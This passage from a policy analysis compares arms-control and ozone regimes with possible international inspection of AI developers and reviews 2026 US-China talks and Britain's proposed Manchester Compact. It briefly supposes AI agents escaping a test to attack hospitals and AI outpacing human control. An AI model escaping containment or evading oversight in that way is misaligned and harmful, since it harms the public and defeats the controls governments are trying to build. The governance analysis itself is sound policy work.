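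| Nuclear safeguards | About 190 states | IAEA inspectors, helped by national intelligence | The Security Council, but late in North Korea's case | Few states built weapons, but North Korea did |
| Ozone treaty | Every country | Scientists measuring the air | China, by enforcing its own law | Most CFC use ended; illegal emissions fell |

Larger groups did not always do worse in these cases, contrary to what the theory of group size might suggest. The ozone treaty, which covers every country, did better than Responsible Care, which had fewer than 200 companies. But the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many parties an inspector needs to watch. Only eight states declared chemical weapons, and few companies produced CFCs on a large scale. The number of companies that have signed AI commitments is a similarly poor guide.

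Researchers could assess Responsible Care because the law made every large factory report its emissions, whether or not it had joined. AI developers publish no comparable figures. Regulators could require them to report security incidents and test results in a standard form. But the worst harms may be too rare to appear in such data, so the absence of a catastrophe would not show that a developer had been careful.

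AI developers compete much more fiercely than the nuclear utilities did, and the United States has no regulator with settled legal powers to stop them. Congress could create some of the mutual interest the utilities had by making frontier developers share the cost of each other's accidents. If ten developers each had to pay a tenth of the damages, each would want to know how the other nine tested their models. Their shared inspectors would probably need a regulator they could turn to, as INPO had. As with ordinary liability, the incentive would be weaker for accidents too large for the companies to pay for.

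Inspectors could miss a small AI model as easily as a laboratory that makes a dangerous pathogen with ordinary equipment. Large training runs are easier to detect, but someone could copy the finished model onto a few disks. Chemical weapons inspectors can watch a state burn the last of its declared nerve agent, but no one can be sure that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

Counting AI chips looks more like the IAEA's work. However, the computing needed for a given AI ability shrinks much more each year than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. An AI inspectorate would also have to inspect the United States and China, which both have vetoes in the Security Council. If it caught either cheating, it would have even less chance of securing sanctions than the IAEA had with North Korea.

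The ozone treaty had two advantages that an AI treaty would lack. CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample, so scientists in South Korea and Japan could find a Chinese violation without entering China. Manufacturers could also switch to other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators. A training run uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but it releases no gas that can be detected from another country, and a developer told to halt its most capable model has no equally profitable substitute. China could shut down a few foam factories and lose little, but either China or the United States would lose far more by stopping one of its leading AI developers.

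## Whether an international regime could be agreed and built in time

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither government has offered to stop a leading developer. Britain wanted the world's largest economies to sign a wider pact within a year. None of these plans yet gives anyone the right to inspect a developer in another country.

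### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Officials had last held such talks two years earlier, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). The two sides may want different things from the new dialogue. In the earlier talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China was pursuing a broader effort to steady relations, while the United States focused more narrowly on safety and national security. If that is still so, a friendly meeting could satisfy Beijing without producing a rule.

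Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. The White House then published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The first of these was to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

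If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked American hospitals, a quick call from Beijing could keep Washington from treating the accident as an act of war. But unless the two governments agree on which incidents they must report, China could stay silent without breaking any promise, and so could the United States if the agents were American.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, described a slightly larger agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

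Nine days later the presidents met in Shenzhen. In China's published account, Xi asked both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). On the American side, Bessent went further, telling the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement.

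The Chinese account mentions no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, and Washington has not explained whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. An officer who took three seconds to accept a machine's list of targets would arguably be "involved". In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed on a narrower and clearer rule, that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

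Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### How far the two governments would go

Trump's statements on regulating AI seem inconsistent. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. Yet after Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

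All three could mean that he would accept a deal between two powers but not an international body with authority over American companies. His administration's plans for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, support this reading. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, Stan (2026) reports that a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. That position rules out an inspectorate on the IAEA model, at least for now, but it might leave room for American and Chinese inspectors who report only to their own governments.

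Limits on development itself look further off. Trump said in the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is short for super intelligence, his preferred term). A leader who sees AI as a race that one side will win has little reason to slow down in return for a rival's promise to do the same.

Beijing has not accepted a slowdown either. Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen are about human control and do not mention the pace of development. The foreign ministry had criticised Amodei's September essay, but he had combined the slowdown with tighter chip controls on China, so the criticism is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an equal limit on both countries.

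Washington has since tightened those controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which had been a large gap in the earlier rules. The change took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing objected. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, believes that the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

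Some analysts suspect that China wants talks more than results. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen says Xi's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Delay gives Chinese chipmakers time to improve. It also suits an American government that thinks it is winning, so neither side loses much if the talks produce no agreement.

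### Britain's Manchester Compact

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has made the most ambitious current proposal from a head of government. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself with little or no human direction. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and he wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year.

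His warning drew on a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute believes AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it is "highly uncertain" about the pace, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. It also found "significant limitations" in present safety methods and no reliable proof that those methods would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

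Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the compact:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The third comes closest to inspection, but it does not yet specify who would choose the experts, what they could see or what would happen if a developer turned them away. The fourth is so broad that no government could show that another had broken it. Because Burnham has not asked for a limit on training or for a pause, the compact should be easier to sign but would do less about the danger he describes.

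Burnham has so far received little support. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his position with Trump's wish to win the race against China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, says that the compact would need American and Chinese approval and that few people know what form it would take. It also says that Burnham will probably avoid any big move when he takes over the G20 in Miami later in December, and start with private talks instead.

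One official quoted there suggests something like a coalition of the willing, in which middle powers go first. Japan, South Korea and the EU could pressure developers through chip supplies and access to their markets. But most frontier developers would remain under governments outside the coalition.

Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. In April 2009, about seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers failed, G20 leaders agreed to create the Financial Stability Board. The board coordinates national regulators but cannot itself fine banks. Governments can therefore set up a common body quickly in a crisis, though in this case they already had banking regulators with legal powers and experienced staff.

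### What existing bodies can do

The United Nations has two new bodies for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research on AI's risks and benefits, as the UN's climate panel does for climate change, and can give governments a shared account of the evidence. The dialogue lets small countries take part in a debate that the United States and China otherwise dominate. The panel published its first report in time for the dialogue's first session in Geneva, where all 193 member states could discuss it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Neither body can inspect or penalise developers, and their mandate excludes military AI.

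The network of national AI institutes, which ten governments and the European Commission began to form in 2024, is more practical. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, so they could help settle what a safety test should measure. China was not a founding member, and the network itself has no power to enter or punish a company. Its members have only the powers that their own laws or the developers give them. For example, the European Commission can fine a company under the AI Act, while Burnham is still asking companies to work with the British institute.

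Once in force, the Council of Europe's convention on AI would require its members to set up independent oversight at home and report to each other on what they have done. The convention creates no international inspectors and no fines. It also lets governments exclude activities that protect national security, and the most dangerous secret projects would probably fall under that exclusion.

National agencies would have to do much of the work under any of these arrangements. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' support for talks "produces a channel rather than a process". The budget of the US AI institute is one sign of how far the country is from having such an agency. The institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, Associated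 Press reports. At the 2025 price, $10 million would buy about 320 H100 chips.

### How long treaties have taken

Earlier agreements took between two and seventeen years from the start of formal talks until they came into force.

| Agreement | Formal talks began | Signed | In force | First inspections under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | From 1972 |
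| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | No inspectorate |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2022 | September 2024 | Not by September 2026 | No inspectorate |

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is the most useful comparison, because the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals and still agreed to let each other's inspectors in. The negotiations took six years. For most of that time the two countries disagreed about what to trade, and Soviet negotiators stayed away for over a year. In February 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped insisting that they settle their dispute over missile defence first, and they signed the treaty ten months later. The United States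 set up its inspection agency in January 1988, and its inspectors were working in the Soviet Union by July.

Two governments that want a treaty can therefore move very fast. The number of ratifications required also matters. The missile treaty needed only two. The chemical convention needed 65, and collecting them took nearly four years from the first signatures. But a low requirement doesn't help much when governments are in no hurry. The Council of Europe's convention needs only five ratifications, and it still lacked them two years after it opened for signature.

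Missile inspectors also had an easier job, because they could count missiles, measure them and watch them being destroyed. AI inspectors would need equipment that exists mostly as prototypes. Optimists estimate that governments could build verification for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Engineers could test the equipment while diplomats negotiated the treaty, so if the engineering took three years and the negotiation two, the whole project could take about three years, followed perhaps by a period of installation. That period would start only when the serious effort began, and no government is yet spending on that scale.

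### The argument that there is no time

AI could change a great deal during even a short negotiation. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Burnham said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months. The amount of compute needed to build a dangerous model is also falling. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, it will fall ninefold in two years and about 1,300-fold in six and a half, the length of the missile talks. By the end of talks that long, a limit of 10^26 operations set at the start would allow a model as capable as one that would take more than 10^29 operations to train today, which is over a hundred times the compute used for the present leading models.

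This is a strong objection to a treaty with a fixed limit. A treaty can avoid the problem by letting its members change the limit without renegotiating the treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can tighten existing controls on a chemical by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the change binds even those who voted against it. The United States and China would probably each want a veto over such changes, and that would slow the changes down.

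The harder version of the objection is that AI may become uncontrollable before inspections begin. How much this matters depends on how soon such a system is built and how long the regime takes to set up, and nobody knows either. If there is a 20% chance each year that a developer builds a system too powerful for inspections to matter, a regime ready in three years would have a 51% chance of being in time. The chance would fall to 23% if the regime took as long as the missile treaty, and to 2% if it took as long as the chemical convention. If the yearly chance were 5%, the three figures would be 86%, 72% and 42%.

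A belief in very rapid progress counts heavily against a large treaty negotiated at the usual speed, but much less against a quick agreement between two governments. Even a one-in-four chance of preventing a catastrophe might justify the effort. Slowing development would also give negotiators more time, but the leading developers or their governments would have to cooperate on this before a treaty required them to.

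### Starting with notification

Supporters of a gradual approach would avoid this difficulty by having a few states start with what they can do now. These states would first warn each other of incidents, then exchange tests, and add inspections once the equipment worked. Xiao similarly argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. An American president can agree to a hotline or a testing exchange on his own authority, while a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. However, the next president could cancel such an agreement more easily than a treaty.

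The Cold War offers some support for advocates of gradual AI agreements. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline the following June and had it working by the end of August. In 1975, 35 countries in Europe and North America promised to announce their largest military exercises in advance. In 1986 they made the notices compulsory, extended them to smaller exercises, and gave each other the right to send inspectors, whom the host could not refuse. Advocates of gradual AI agreements have this sequence in mind, but moving from the first promises to compulsory notices and inspections took eleven years.

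Some early steps could make later ones easier. If each country notified the other of every training run above an agreed size, each could check the notices against the large data centres its satellites had found. Repeated matches would give some grounds for trust, and inspectors could start with any site the notices didn't explain. Exchanging tests would show officials what the other country considers dangerous before either had to accuse the other of a violation.

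But a state can accept notification because it requires little, so its compliance is weak evidence of whether it would open a secret laboratory. Leaders can also present a hotline as sufficient and lose interest in anything stricter. The talks are easy to break off. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan, and disputes over chips or Taiwan could end the AI dialogue in the same way.

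### What to watch in 2027

The first test of the gradual approach will be the next serious incident that crosses a border. The approach would have produced a benefit without a treaty if the responsible government used the new channel within hours to tell the other something it did not already know. The channel would seem merely symbolic if the other government learned of the incident from its own spies or the press.

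A written definition of a reportable incident, agreed by both governments, would be a better sign of progress than another summit. So would a published text specifying what a human must approve in military decisions. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects should also produce something observable, such as a joint test with published results. The clearest evidence for the gradual approach would be a visit by one country's inspectors to a working AI data centre in the other, even if they only counted chips.

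The Manchester summit gives the wider effort a deadline. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before Miami, and G20 members' reactions should show whether Washington objects only to new institutions or also to common rules. The compact would begin an international regime if it named the experts who could check developers and gave them a right of access. If it only repeated the four guardrails in general terms, governments would have taken a year to reach roughly the position companies reached at Seoul in 2024.

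The argument that a treaty will come too late would be stronger if a developer showed that its models could build their successors almost unaided while the US and Chinese governments were still discussing what to report. It would also be stronger if a small cluster trained a model as dangerous as today's leading ones, because inspectors could then no longer rely on large data centres to reveal violations, even if Trump and Xi reached an agreement the following month.
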